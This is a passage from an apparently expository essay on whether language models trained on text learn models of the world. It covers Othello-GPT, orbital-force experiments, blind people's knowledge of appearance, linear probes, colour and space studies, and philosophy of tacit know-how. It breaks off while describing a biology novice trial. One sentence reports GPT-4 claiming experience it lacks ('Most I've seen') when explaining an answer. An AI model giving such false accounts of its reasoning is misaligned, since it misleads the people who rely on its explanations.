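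The researchers tested this by giving the network some true forces and training it further to predict the rest. Its predictions were poor. The researchers then used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. It found five different laws in the network's predictions for five samples of solar systems, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include distance. The same program recovered the correct law every time from forces produced by a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

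Different worlds can produce the same text, and this limit affects part of the task. The simulation left out the pull of the planets on each other, so a light planet and a heavy one at the same distance from the sun follow practically the same orbit. The force on the heavy planet is greater, but nothing in the training data shows which planet is heavy. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the network two true forces from each test orbit, so that it only had to work out the distance. The network still failed, and so did one trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses.

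The researchers also ran a small test on three commercial models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training text presumably included Newton's law many times. Each model was given 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt said that the planet was orbiting the sun but not that the values to predict were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. So having a law in the training text doesn't guarantee that a model will use it when it applies, though a test on five solar systems with models from 2025 can't show how general the problem is.

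In a follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) explain why the network had failed to learn gravity. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. The network started with no information that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501, and after training on 20 billion tokens it had learned only an imprecise map of space. Without accurate positions, it could hardly calculate distances, let alone forces.

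Liu and colleagues gave the network ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. Its predictions improved, but it still didn't learn Newton's law. Given the last 100 positions, it fitted an ellipse to them and continued the curve, which is how Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them. Probes could recover the shape of the ellipse from the network's activity almost perfectly (R² about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9).

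When the network could see only the last two positions, the pattern reversed, and the force became readable at 0.999. This is because, over a short time step Δ*t*, the next position is approximately 2*r*ₜ − *r*ₜ₋₁ + *a*Δ*t*², where *r*ₜ and *r*ₜ₋₁ are the last two positions and *a* is the acceleration. The network already has both positions, so it only has to work out the acceleration, which amounts to working out gravity.

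The network that fitted ellipses made the more accurate predictions, which is a problem for Sutskever's argument because better prediction went with a shallower understanding. The ellipse is still a real feature of the solar system, so the network did model its world, but only as deeply as the data required. Learning the law of gravity becomes useful when the same law also has to account for tides, falling apples and cannonballs. A language model's training text covers all of these and includes Newton's explanation, so training on it favours learning the law far more than training on a list of orbits does.

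### Chessboards and floors

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in a 2025 essay that generative AI fails to induce robust models of the world. He wrote that language models lack stable internal representations of things that they can update as events unfold. In one of his examples, models made illegal chess moves even though they could reproduce the rules and had been trained on a vast number of games.

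Othello-GPT suggests that next-token prediction need not cause this, since a small network trained only on Othello moves almost never broke the rules. Chess moves are a tiny part of a general model's training text, so keeping track of the board does little to reduce its loss. But that explanation also supports Marcus's practical point, because many physical situations are rarer in text than chess. In a second interview with Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*, November 2025), Sutskever was more cautious than before and said that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

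In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), Benjamin Spiegel objects to the evidence from games altogether. He points out that people can play Othello with pen and paper but can't sweep a floor that way. An Othello move is already a symbol, so writing it down loses nothing. A complete list of moves determines the position of every disc, while no description of a floor determines the position of every crumb.

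He is right that success at Othello doesn't show that a network could learn about floors from text. The planet experiments offer him some support, since turning continuous positions into tokens was part of what went wrong. But sweeping a floor involves both moving a broom and knowing what the dust will do, and only the second is a matter of prediction. A description doesn't have to include every crumb to make that prediction possible. Someone who reads that a draught is coming through an open door can predict that it will scatter the pile of dust, and decide to shut the door first.

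## What models trained on text know about colour, space and touch

Colour is the standard example of something that words cannot teach. In the seventeenth century the philosopher John Locke argued that no explanation could make a blind person understand it. A blind person who learned that marigolds are yellow might repeat this correctly for life while thinking that "yellow" described how the petals feel. Adults blind from birth are the closest human case to a learner who has the words without the sight, though unlike a text-only model they can touch, hear and move.

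### What people blind from birth know about appearance

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) tested people's knowledge of animals because most blind people have never handled an elephant or a shark. They gave twenty adults blind from birth and twenty sighted adults cards with animals' names in Braille or print. Participants sorted thirty animals into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. For every pair of animals, the researchers counted how many people in each group had put the two in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' counts. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean none. The correlation was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and 0.35 for colour.

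Sighted participants sorted animals into white, pink and grey piles, but blind participants did not. Yet colour was the easiest of the three properties to put into words. Sighted people labelled their colour piles with a word or two, while their labels for shape piles were long and differed from person to person. If blind people learned what animals look like mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour.

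Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly work out what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. Blind participants' errors fit this explanation. When asked whether a wolf, a gorilla or a bear had the most different shape, 70% of sighted participants chose the wolf, while 63% of blind participants chose the gorilla. Half of the blind participants thought that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. The same reasoning helped them with sharks, which have scales too fine to see easily. Among blind participants, 55% said that sharks have scales, compared with 20% of sighted participants.

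Locke had another explanation for the gap between shape and colour. Blind people know shapes by touch, so "round" means the same to them as to anyone else, but they can connect "white" only to other words. Kim and colleagues say their data can't fully rule this out. If Locke is right, text-only models would be as limited in understanding shape as colour, because they have no sense of touch.

### Learning from word patterns

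Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan in effect ran that test in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*. They used programs that give each word a list of numbers, called a vector, by learning to predict which words appear around it. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. The similarities between the animals' vectors correlated with the piles people had made, much more strongly for shape than for colour. These programs have no sense of touch, so touch can't be the whole reason shape is easier to learn than colour.

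Lewis and colleagues took this as evidence that people, too, could learn what things look like from patterns of word use, without much reasoning. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Reply to Lewis et al*, pointed out that on every measure blind and sighted people agreed with each other more than with the program. The program also classified goldfish as having feathers, a mistake no person made.

A weak point in the argument from colour is that people may not mention a fact even when it is easy to put into words. Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles for colours mentioned with the same thirty animals. For 23 of them, the colour mentioned most often was not the typical one ("white elephant" was more common than "grey elephant"), which is another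 case of reporting bias. Blind people may therefore have had poor descriptions to learn from. Ostarek and colleagues add that people can infer that a crow has feathers only if they already know it is a bird, which they probably learn by being told.

Everyone in this exchange accepts that much of the knowledge comes through language, but they disagree about what the learner does with it. The difference matters for machines because a learner that only tracks which words occur together may conclude that goldfish have feathers, while one that combines "goldfish are fish" with "fish have scales" will infer that goldfish have scales, even if no text says so.

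In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours an object is likely to have, a question that hardly any text answers. The objects came in pairs, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and mild painkillers. Blind people's estimates had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people's. Blind participants reasoned from what the object was for. One said that fairy-tale books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention.

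A version of GPT-4 that accepts only text also gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them, and its estimates had an average correlation of about 0.5 with those of either group. Its explanation for the manual began "Most I've seen", which is a good reason not to rely on a model's account of how it reached an answer. Hauptman and colleagues describe this version as trained only on text, but other researchers describe GPT-4 as trained on images too, so its score is not clear evidence of what a model can learn from text alone.

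Knowledge of colour can also be present but go largely unused. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, most blind participants in an earlier study named the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately but did not use colour when sorting them.

Studies of blind people are less informative about LeCun's cup on a table, since a blind person can pick up a cup. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports an experiment in which blind and sighted people silently acted out words. Blind people gestured less often than sighted people for animals and for objects that nobody can hold, but equally often for objects people handle. Blind people's knowledge of cups may come from handling them, so it doesn't show what words alone can teach.

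### How a probe works

Researchers can question a model, as Hauptman and colleagues did, or look for the knowledge inside it with a probe. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, did this for geography:

1. They gave the model the name of a place and recorded its internal activity at one layer of the network, several thousand numbers in all.
2. They repeated this for thousands of names and stacked the records in a table *A*, with one row per name. A second table, *Y*, held each place's true latitude and longitude.
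3. They looked for a set of weights *W* that makes *AW* as close as possible to *Y*, by minimising ‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + *λ*‖*W*‖². The last term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its examples.
4. They tested the probe on names that it had not been trained on.

Researchers usually keep probes this simple because a more powerful probe might compute the answer itself from fragments of information, whereas a linear one can only weight and add the numbers it receives.

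A high score on new names shows that the information is in the network's activity and is easy to extract, but it doesn't show that the network uses it. To test that, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the output changes accordingly, as Li and colleagues did with Othello-GPT.

The probe may also supply the structure it seems to find. Suppose a model records only which country each place is in. From its training examples, the probe can learn one latitude and longitude for France and another for Peru, and then put every French town in the middle of France. The result would look like a world map, but the geography would have come from the answers the researchers gave the probe. One check is to shuffle the answers and see whether the probe fits them equally well. Another is to leave a whole country out of the probe's training and then test whether it can locate that country's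 towns.

### Colours and compass points

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested whether BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA arrange colours by how similar they look to people. These text-only models were small even by 2021 standards. The researchers started with 330 colour chips, each named by 51 English speakers. They placed the chips in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look.

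The researchers compared how similar the 18 most common colour words are inside the model with how similar the colours are in CIELAB, a colour space designed to match human vision. When the words appeared in plain sentences such as "the skirt is red", BERT's best layer scored 0.24 on Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1. This means that, for two pairs of colours picked at random (red with orange and red with green, say), BERT and CIELAB rank the same pair as closer roughly 62% of the time, or (1 + 0.24)/2, compared with 50% for guessing.

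A linear probe did better, explaining a share of the variation in the chips' colours that was 0.76 higher with the real colours than with shuffled ones. But the same kind of probe scored 0.70 to 0.72 on counts of which words occur near each colour word, so most of what it found in BERT was available without a neural network. Even simple word counts from text therefore contain a rough map of the colours.

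The map was less reliable for unusual colour names. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idobro (2023), in *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, used almost a million names that internet users had invented for shades, such as "mustard taxi yellow" and "mysterious skyscape". The match with real colours was low and fell as the names became more subjective, though a sighted reader would also struggle to identify the exact shade from a name like "mysterious skyscape". Yet the models were surprisingly good at choosing the word that relates two shades, for example that "rotten meat red" is *darker* than "ripe red pepper". Loyola and colleagues infer that the models had learned some of the relations between colours but could not convert them into positions in colour space.

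If a model has learned how words for directions or colours relate to each other, a few examples might be enough to connect those words to the world. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested this with small text grids of zeros containing a single 1. A 1 near the top right, for example, stood for "northeast". The prompt gave examples of some directions, such as north and east, and the model had to name others, such as south and west. For colours, the prompt paired names with RGB codes, the three numbers that tell a screen how much red, green and blue to show.

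A model might have memorised such codes from web pages, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the worlds. A person lost in the woods who is wrongly told that east is "north" will conclude that west is "south". The relations between the directions still hold even though all the labels are wrong. A model that relies on those relations should do as well in a rotated world as in the original, and should fail when the researchers assign the labels at random.

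GPT-3, released in 2020, did this, though not very accurately. These are the percentages of first answers that were right for directions and colours missing from the examples:

| | Real world | Rotated world | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28% | 27% | 13% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% |

GPT-3 got 60% of the compass directions right when given three tries. Guessing among the eight directions would be right 13% of the time, and the much smaller GPT-2 models did about that well. The scoring for colours was generous, with "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red".

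Geometry explains why a model can learn so much from a few examples. On a flat grid, once north is known, east can only be on one of two sides, and knowing both fixes all eight directions. The experiment used GPT-3, a poor learner by today's standards, and covered only things that people can type out as a grid or a code. It supports the intermediate view that a system can read first and then needs only a little experience.

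### Maps, dates and the use of what a probe finds

Gurnee and Tegmark tested Llama-2, a family of text-only models that Meta released in 2023, on almost 40,000 places around the world. For the largest model, with 70 billion weights, the probe's R² was 0.91 on places it had not been trained on. R² was 0.86 for places in the United States but only 0.36 within New York City, where many of the places were obscure schools, churches and bridges. The same method recovered the death dates of historical figures (0.84) and the release dates of songs, films and books (0.89). Larger models did better on every dataset.

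To test whether the probe had merely memorised where each country is, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of its training. The error for each place was the share of all places that the probe put closer to its true location than it put the place itself, so random guessing would give 50%. The error was 7% when the probe had trained on other places in the same country and 16% when it had not. The probe tended to put a left-out country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark treat this as weak evidence that the model itself contains the layout and the probe converts it to latitude and longitude.

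They also changed the model's activity, which is a stronger test than only reading it. In the smallest Llama-2, they found a single neuron whose activity tracked when a work came out. They gave the model a sentence about a famous song, film or book that ended "was written in 19" and set the neuron to different values. The model's predicted decade changed each time. So the model uses something like what the probe reads, at least for dates.

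A map of the world is an odd test of perceptual knowledge, because almost everyone learns the layout of the continents from maps and books rather than by perceiving it. Many Wikipedia articles also give a place's latitude and longitude, so the model's training text may have contained the answers. The result does show that a network trained only to predict text can arrange scattered facts in a consistent space.

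*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, August 2026) examines six models that read and write only text and have 24 to 123 billion weights. Its 46 tasks cover language, formal reasoning such as arithmetic, social reasoning, and physical reasoning. The nine physical tasks are about how objects and materials behave, and cover topics such as buoyancy, elasticity and stability. Each problem is paired with a near-copy that has a different answer. For example, sunlight falls on a calm lake in one version and on ploughed earth in the other, and the model has to say whether the surface reflects or absorbs it.

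The researchers scored each neuron by multiplying how much its activity differed between the two versions by how strongly the model's answer depended on that activity. They then compared the top-scoring 0.1% of neurons for each task. Tasks in the same area shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and tasks in different areas shared 3.0%.

Then they replaced the neurons' activity with what it would have been for the other version of the problem. Doing this to the neurons for one physical task lowered accuracy by 16.0 percentage points on the other physical tasks and by 4.1 points on tasks in the other three areas. The damaged models reached wrong physical conclusions but still wrote grammatical sentences. Damaging the language neurons caused grammatical errors but left the reasoning mostly intact.

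Physical problems share vocabulary as well as physics, so neurons that respond only to words about objects might produce the same pattern. Han and colleagues reasonably reply that GPT-2, which represents word meanings but can't solve the problems, separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. The result counts against the view that a model answers physical questions with the same mechanisms it uses for grammar. It doesn't measure how well the models reason about physics, because the researchers kept only problems that the models had already solved in both versions. The models had also been trained further to follow instructions, so next-token prediction may not fully explain the result.

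### Pitch, taste and other judgements

*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with questions that psychologists ask people in experiments on the senses. Each prompt gave three example ratings from people, then descriptions of two stimuli, such as the codes for two colours, and the model rated how similar they were. The researchers compared averages of ten model ratings with people's judgements. The table gives the best model's correlation.

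| Domain | Stimuli | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones | 0.92 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | 0.89 |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.89 |
| Consonants | 16 recordings | 0.57 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | 0.54 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | 0.42 |

These are six kinds of judgement and not six senses. Four of them concern hearing, and none concerns touch or smell.

People's own ratings of consonants agreed with each other at only 0.46, so the models' figure for consonants is better than it looks. For pitch, the models reproduced a well-known effect in Western listeners, who hear two notes an octave apart as more alike than notes slightly closer together. The human ratings for pitch and consonants were new, so the models can't have memorised them, but the other four sets came from published research.

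Still, the three highest scores are in domains that people have long described with numbers. An octave is a doubling of frequency, as any book on music theory explains, and GPT-4's explanations of its ratings included octaves and ratios. The loudness tones differed only in decibels, so a model might get close to human ratings largely by subtracting one figure from another. Agreement was weaker for taste and timbre, which have no such scale. The results show that text contains much of what scientists and musicians have worked out about perception, but they are weaker evidence that a model can recover perceptions that nobody has measured.

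The names GPT-4 chose for 330 colours broadly matched people's, and in Russian it separated light blue from dark blue as Russian speakers do. But "turquoise" was its usual name for 46 of the colours, compared with 15 for English speakers.

### Whether text and images lead to the same place

Results like these suggested to some researchers that models trained on different data develop similar internal representations. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argued that text and photographs both reflect the same world, so networks' representations should converge as the networks get better at modelling either one.

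If that is right, Bender and Koller's octopus is in a better position than they supposed, because a few pairs of words and pictures might connect a text-only model's whole vocabulary to what a camera records. A sailor could do something similar with two charts of the same islands, one showing only names and the other only coastlines. If the distances between islands agree, the sailor can match a few points, lay one chart over the other and name every island.

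Merullo et al. (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, had already tested a strong form of this idea. They froze the weights of a text-only model, so that it could learn nothing more, and trained one linear projection, a table of multipliers like the *W* in a probe, to convert a vision model's output into a prompt for the text model. The text model performed competitively on tasks involving images. A linear projection can rotate and stretch a space but can't add much understanding, so the text model must already have had representations that fit much of what the pictures showed. However, the projection had to learn from images, so the experiment shows that text prepares a model to use visual input but doesn't show that text can replace that input.

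Convergence would also be of limited help with touch, because photographs don't record how heavy a cup is or how hard someone has to push a table. A text model could match an image model perfectly and still lack this information.

### Where the match with people breaks down

The strongest evidence against recovering perception from text comes from a much broader comparison. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared language models' ratings of words with human ratings of about 4,442 words from two surveys, of 829 and 3,500 people. The ratings cover nonsensory qualities, such as how emotional a word is, and how strongly people experience each thing through the senses and through movements of the body.

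The models were most similar to people on the nonsensory qualities, less similar on the sensory ones and hardly similar at all on the motor ones, as LeCun's side would predict. An earlier paper, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), similarly concluded that models can learn about emotion from language alone but have a poor knowledge of sensation and movement.

This conflicts less with the results of Marjieh and colleagues than it seems to. Books explain which notes resemble each other, but hardly any explain how much a person's experience of a table involves the arms or torso, which only someone with a body has ever had a reason to notice. The two studies also measure different things. A rating is a report about human experience, so a system could misjudge how much pushing a table involves the torso and still correctly predict what happens to the cup.

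Xu and colleagues also found that models with visual training were more like people on the visual qualities. This counts against the strongest form of convergence, because if text alone led to the same representations as images, adding images should have made little difference. Marjieh and colleagues found no such benefit. GPT-4 improved on the average of the earlier models by 0.15 for colour, but by 0.16 for both pitch and taste, which it could hardly have learned from images. They attribute the improvement to its richer training text. Neither comparison isolates the effect of images, because GPT-4 differs from its predecessors in many other ways.

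Newer models have not closed the gap, at least in what they say unprompted. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeats two experiments in which people list the properties that an abstract word brings to mind. People's lists include sensations, feelings and social situations, and the lists from 21 models differed from them in a large and consistent way. This counts against the view that text covers everything except the senses, because if that were true, models should do well on abstract words. The paper also reports that Google's Gemma models contain features that correspond to sensation, inner states and social life, so the models have some of the information but do not draw on it as people do.

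Colour is no longer a good example of what language models lack. In *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-4's ratings of how strongly people associate 71 colours with various concepts, some abstract, correlated strongly with people's own ratings. GPT-4 was also trained on images, but the older text-only models had already learned roughly how the colours are arranged. Xu and colleagues found the widest gap in movement, which photographs also barely record.

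## Skills and know-how that people cannot put into words

People find bodily skill hard to explain, and movement is also where language models' ratings of words differ most from people's. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle introduced the standard terms for this subject in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), which distinguishes knowing *that* something is the case from knowing *how* to do something. Someone can know that a piano has 88 keys without knowing how to play it. Ryle was arguing against the view that know-how consists of knowing facts, which he called the "intellectualist legend". Browning and LeCun likewise treat trained skill as a format of knowledge separate from language.

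The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out Gilbert Ryle's arguments against the "intellectualist legend", the view that knowing how to do something is a matter of knowing facts. Ryle pointed out that no list of truths would turn a stupid player of a game into a clever one. He also argued that the view leads to a regress. If doing anything intelligently required first considering a fact, then considering that fact intelligently would require first considering another, and nobody could ever begin. Defenders of the view answer that people often use facts without considering them, as when someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes without thinking about how doors work. That answer deals with the regress, but it doesn't explain why a player could learn any number of truths about a game and still play it stupidly.

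Ryle also observed that people learn facts and skills differently: "Truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated." By that test, a text-only model learns procedures, because it improves gradually with training, much as a pianist does with practice. Othello-GPT learned to make legal moves this way. So text can teach know-how when the skill consists of producing text, such as game moves in notation, proofs or computer programs. It is much less clear whether text can teach physical skills.

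### What the bicycle formula leaves out

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote about tacit knowledge, which people use but do not or cannot put into words. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes his slogan from the mid-1960s, "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example is riding a bicycle. He wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that a cyclist may have no idea how to keep balance, or an entirely wrong one, and still ride happily.

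Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, also gave the rule that a cyclist obeys without knowing it. Gravity tips a leaning bicycle further over, while steering towards the lean tips it back up. The two effects cancel when

*r* = *v*² / (*g* tan *θ*),

where *r* is the radius of the turn, *v* the speed, *g* 9.8 metres per second squared, and *θ* the angle of lean from the vertical. (Polanyi used a simpler version that is accurate for small angles.) At 5 metres per second and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is 25/(9.8 × 0.0875), or about 29 metres. If the wheels are a metre apart, the rider has to turn the front one by about 2 degrees. At a lean of 10 degrees, the radius falls to about 14 metres.

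Memorising this formula doesn't enable anyone to ride. A cyclist can't measure the lean in degrees while riding and has very little time to respond. If we treat the bicycle and rider as a weight balanced a metre above the road, a lean of 5 degrees doubles in about four-tenths of a second unless the rider corrects it. The balance that the formula describes is also unstable. A rider on a 29-metre curve who wobbles from 5 degrees to 6 now needs a 24-metre curve and will keep tipping unless the steering tightens, so staying upright takes continual correction. Recordings of blindfolded riders, on a bicycle without the usual self-steadying features, suggest that after a short delay they turned the handlebars mainly in response to how fast the bicycle was tipping, and added occasional sharp corrections.

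That description of what riders do is itself in words. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes the sociologist Harry Collins, who suggested that a robot with much faster reactions than a person's might ride by using Polanyi's formula. So people can write down much of what cycling involves, but a human reader cannot carry out the instructions in time.

Theorists also took a long time to agree on what keeps a bicycle upright. Physics Today's *The stability of the bicycle* reports that some doubted the spin of such a light front wheel could steady a heavily laden bicycle, and that one suggested the rider helps by twisting the wheel. The article describes an attempt to investigate by building a bicycle that nobody could ride. A model trained only on the earlier theories would have learned conflicting explanations, while children could ride without having read any of them.

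Polanyi thought instructions had some use. He imagined someone who has never seen a car learning a driving manual by heart. Once at the wheel, this person has to find out which objects the manual refers to and how to carry out its instructions. With experience, the driver thinks less about the text and relies on skill. Polanyi believed the learner adds something that no teacher could have told them. His example fits the intermediate view, but it doesn't show how much practice a learner needs or how much of it a good manual saves.

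### Whether know-how is knowledge of facts

In *Knowing How*, Stanley and Williamson (2001) defended the view Ryle had attacked, that knowing how to do something is a kind of factual knowledge. Part of their case comes from grammar. "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper" is true if Mary knows a fact that answers the question of where she could find one. "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" appears to have the same form, so it should be true if Hannah knows a fact that answers how she could ride one, namely that a certain way of riding is a way for her to ride.

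A swimming instructor can point to someone in the pool and truthfully tell a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner now knows the fact but would still sink. This seems to be an easy counterexample to Stanley and Williamson's view that knowing how is knowing a fact, but they add a condition that rules it out. In the wording that Bzdak (2008) quotes in *On Amnesia and Knowing-How*, Hannah, the rider in their example, must entertain the fact "under a practical mode of presentation". Roughly, she has to think of the way of riding as someone who can act on it does, not as a spectator does.

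Critics suspect that this condition reintroduces know-how under another name. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that it doesn't solve the problem that a person could know any given fact about swimming and still not know how to swim. Stanley later suggested instead that a swimmer knows how she could swim in her present physical state, whereas a beginner knows only how she could swim after training. Glick's counterexample, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is Mary, a skilled swimmer who forgets how to swim although her body hasn't changed. She watches a recording of herself swimming the day before and learns that this is how she can swim right now, but she would still drown.

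Evidence from amnesia supports the same conclusion, though less decisively. After brain surgery, a patient known as HM could not form new memories of facts, but over ten trials he got better at tracing a star while watching only its reflection in a mirror. His skill seems to have improved without any new knowledge of facts. But somebody had to remind him what the task was before each trial, so knowing facts still played some part in his performance.

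The philosopher Carlotta Pavese tries to clarify the practical mode of presentation by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task down into operations the machine can already carry out. A recipe's instruction to fold in the egg whites works for a cook who can fold. For anyone else, the writer can describe the turn of the wrist and the angle of the spoon, but the instructions eventually have to end in movements the reader can already make. How much know-how a text conveys therefore depends on the reader as well as the text, and a text-only model has no movements of its own for the instructions to end in.

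Even if Stanley and Williamson are right that know-how is knowledge of facts, text might still be unable to pass it on. Some philosophers who agree with them make this point by comparing know-how to what an eyewitness knows. The witness knows a fact, but can't give that knowledge to someone else just by reporting it.

In 2017 Stanley and Williamson changed their account of skill from a stock of facts to a disposition to acquire knowledge, because skilled people cope with situations they have never faced. A cyclist who hits gravel has to find out what the bicycle is doing at that moment, and nobody can write that in a manual beforehand.

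### The unsaid, the body and the community

Philosophers have mostly asked what know-how is, whereas Collins asks why people haven't put it into words. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a response to reviews of his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, he divides tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what has kept people from stating it, and warns that most real skills involve all three.

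He calls knowledge relational when people could state it but don't, perhaps because they are keeping a secret or because an expert doesn't realise what a newcomer needs to be told. In a review for the Polanyi Society's journal, the physician Stephen Henry gives the example of a doctor who is running late and doesn't notice that a patient is annoyed, though either of them could have put this into words. Text can carry relational knowledge once somebody writes it down, and much of what reporting bias leaves out of text is of this kind.

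Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the limits of human bodies and brains, and cycling is the usual example. Collins thinks that people could in principle make it explicit, because what prevents us from using the rule is our slowness. He gives the example of cycling on the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth of the Earth's. A 5-degree lean there would take about a second to double, so a rider might have time to think. He takes the same view of typing. Skilled typists slow down if they consciously follow the rules they first learned, but he thinks this is only a fact about humans, since a machine could type by rules at any speed.

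*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that Collins confuses a task with someone's knowledge of how to do it. A typist's skill doesn't become less tacit because an engineer has built a typing machine. The objection is fair, and it separates two things that text might provide, a description of a skill and the skill itself. Written instructions could describe typing so completely that a reader could predict every keystroke and still lack a typist's skill.

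Collins calls the remaining kind of knowledge collective. People acquire it by living in a community, and examples include knowing when to laugh at a joke and how to drive in Chinese traffic. He says a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but it cannot judge how far a loaf may fall short before it is unacceptable. In *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, Taber (2013) explains that Collins locates such knowledge in society, where connections between people's brains resemble those between the neurons of a single brain. Collins sees no way to make it explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that some genius may find one.

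Collins treats the body as a practical difficulty and society as the real barrier, which is almost the reverse of LeCun's view that machines handle language far better than the physical world. Language models have so far done better with what Collins considered hard. They write idiomatically and explain jokes, although nobody has written out the rules for either. They picked up this knowledge from many examples of people using it, much as a newcomer does, so a learner can sometimes get from text what no text states. This doesn't refute Collins, since the knowledge is still not explicit. For the baker's loaf, a model would need complaints, reviews and arguments about bread, and a particular bakery's standards may never appear in print.

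### The laser builders

Collins's best-known evidence comes from physics. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, in the 1970s he visited six of the seven British laboratories trying to build a TEA laser, a new type of carbon dioxide laser that already worked in the United States. He found that nobody succeeded using written sources alone, and that every scientist who copied the laser had learned something crucial through personal contact and discussion.

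One such detail was the length of the electrical lead at the top of the laser. The lead had to be short because a long one had too much inductance. Early builders did not necessarily know that the length mattered, but those who copied an existing laser also used a short lead, and their lasers worked. Anyone working from a written description that left out the length could easily make the lead too long.

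*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* questions whether this was knowledge at all, since nobody seems to have had it. The builders just reproduced a feature of the object they were copying. A physical object can therefore pass on information that its makers never noticed, and collecting more of the builders' writing from that time would not have helped because they could not have written it down.

But the obstacle was temporary. Once somebody understood the problem, one sentence about keeping the lead short was enough to state the solution. Collins now classes much of the laser builders' tacit knowledge as relational, meaning that it could have been written down. His study is good evidence that the papers available in one field at one time were not enough, even for trained physicists who could work with the equipment directly. It provides little evidence about whether a fuller record would have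 been enough, and a model trained on today's web can learn about the lead from Collins's own articles.

### Fluency without practice

Collins and his colleague Robert Evans also described interactional expertise, the ability to talk about a craft as its practitioners do without being able to practise it. This comes closer to what a language model might have. A sociologist, journalist or manager may acquire this expertise through long conversation with experts. Collins spent years among physicists who study gravitational waves. When he and one of them answered the same technical questions, most of the specialists who judged the answers could not tell which were his.

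If this is right, people can learn much of what practitioners know by talking with them. Someone who has never built a detector can learn which problems matter, which shortcuts are risky and what a sensible colleague would try next. A text-only model would be an extreme case because it would learn entirely from what people say, without any practice.

The comparison between Collins and a language model is limited in two ways. Collins learned by conversation, so he could ask when he didn't follow, and the physicists could correct him, while a model in pretraining can only read exchanges between other people. He also had a lifetime of experience handling objects, and he could see the equipment the physicists were discussing. His fluency shows that a person can do without practice in one particular craft, but it doesn't show that a learner can do without physical experience altogether.

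Interactional expertise also does not, by definition, guarantee practical ability. Philosophers who agree with Stanley and Williamson use the example of a ski instructor who knows how to do a stunt but can't perform it. Their opponents reply that the instructor knows only how *one* does it, not how to do it herself. A pupil may learn a lot from her whichever description is right.

### A trial with 153 novices

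Tests of practical laboratory knowledge use questions that a colleague at the next bench might ask. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that the strongest models outperform experts on tests of planning experiments, troubleshooting them, and general biological knowledge. But tests such as LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test consist of questions and short tasks on a computer, so they can't show whether somebody who follows a model's advice will succeed in a real laboratory.

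Hong and colleagues therefore ran a randomised trial in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for eight weeks of four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 could use the internet but not language models. Everyone worked alone on the same five tasks, which ranged from measuring liquids accurately to growing cells and assembling DNA. The researchers gave participants goals and safety training but no instructions for the tasks, and let them try as often as they liked.

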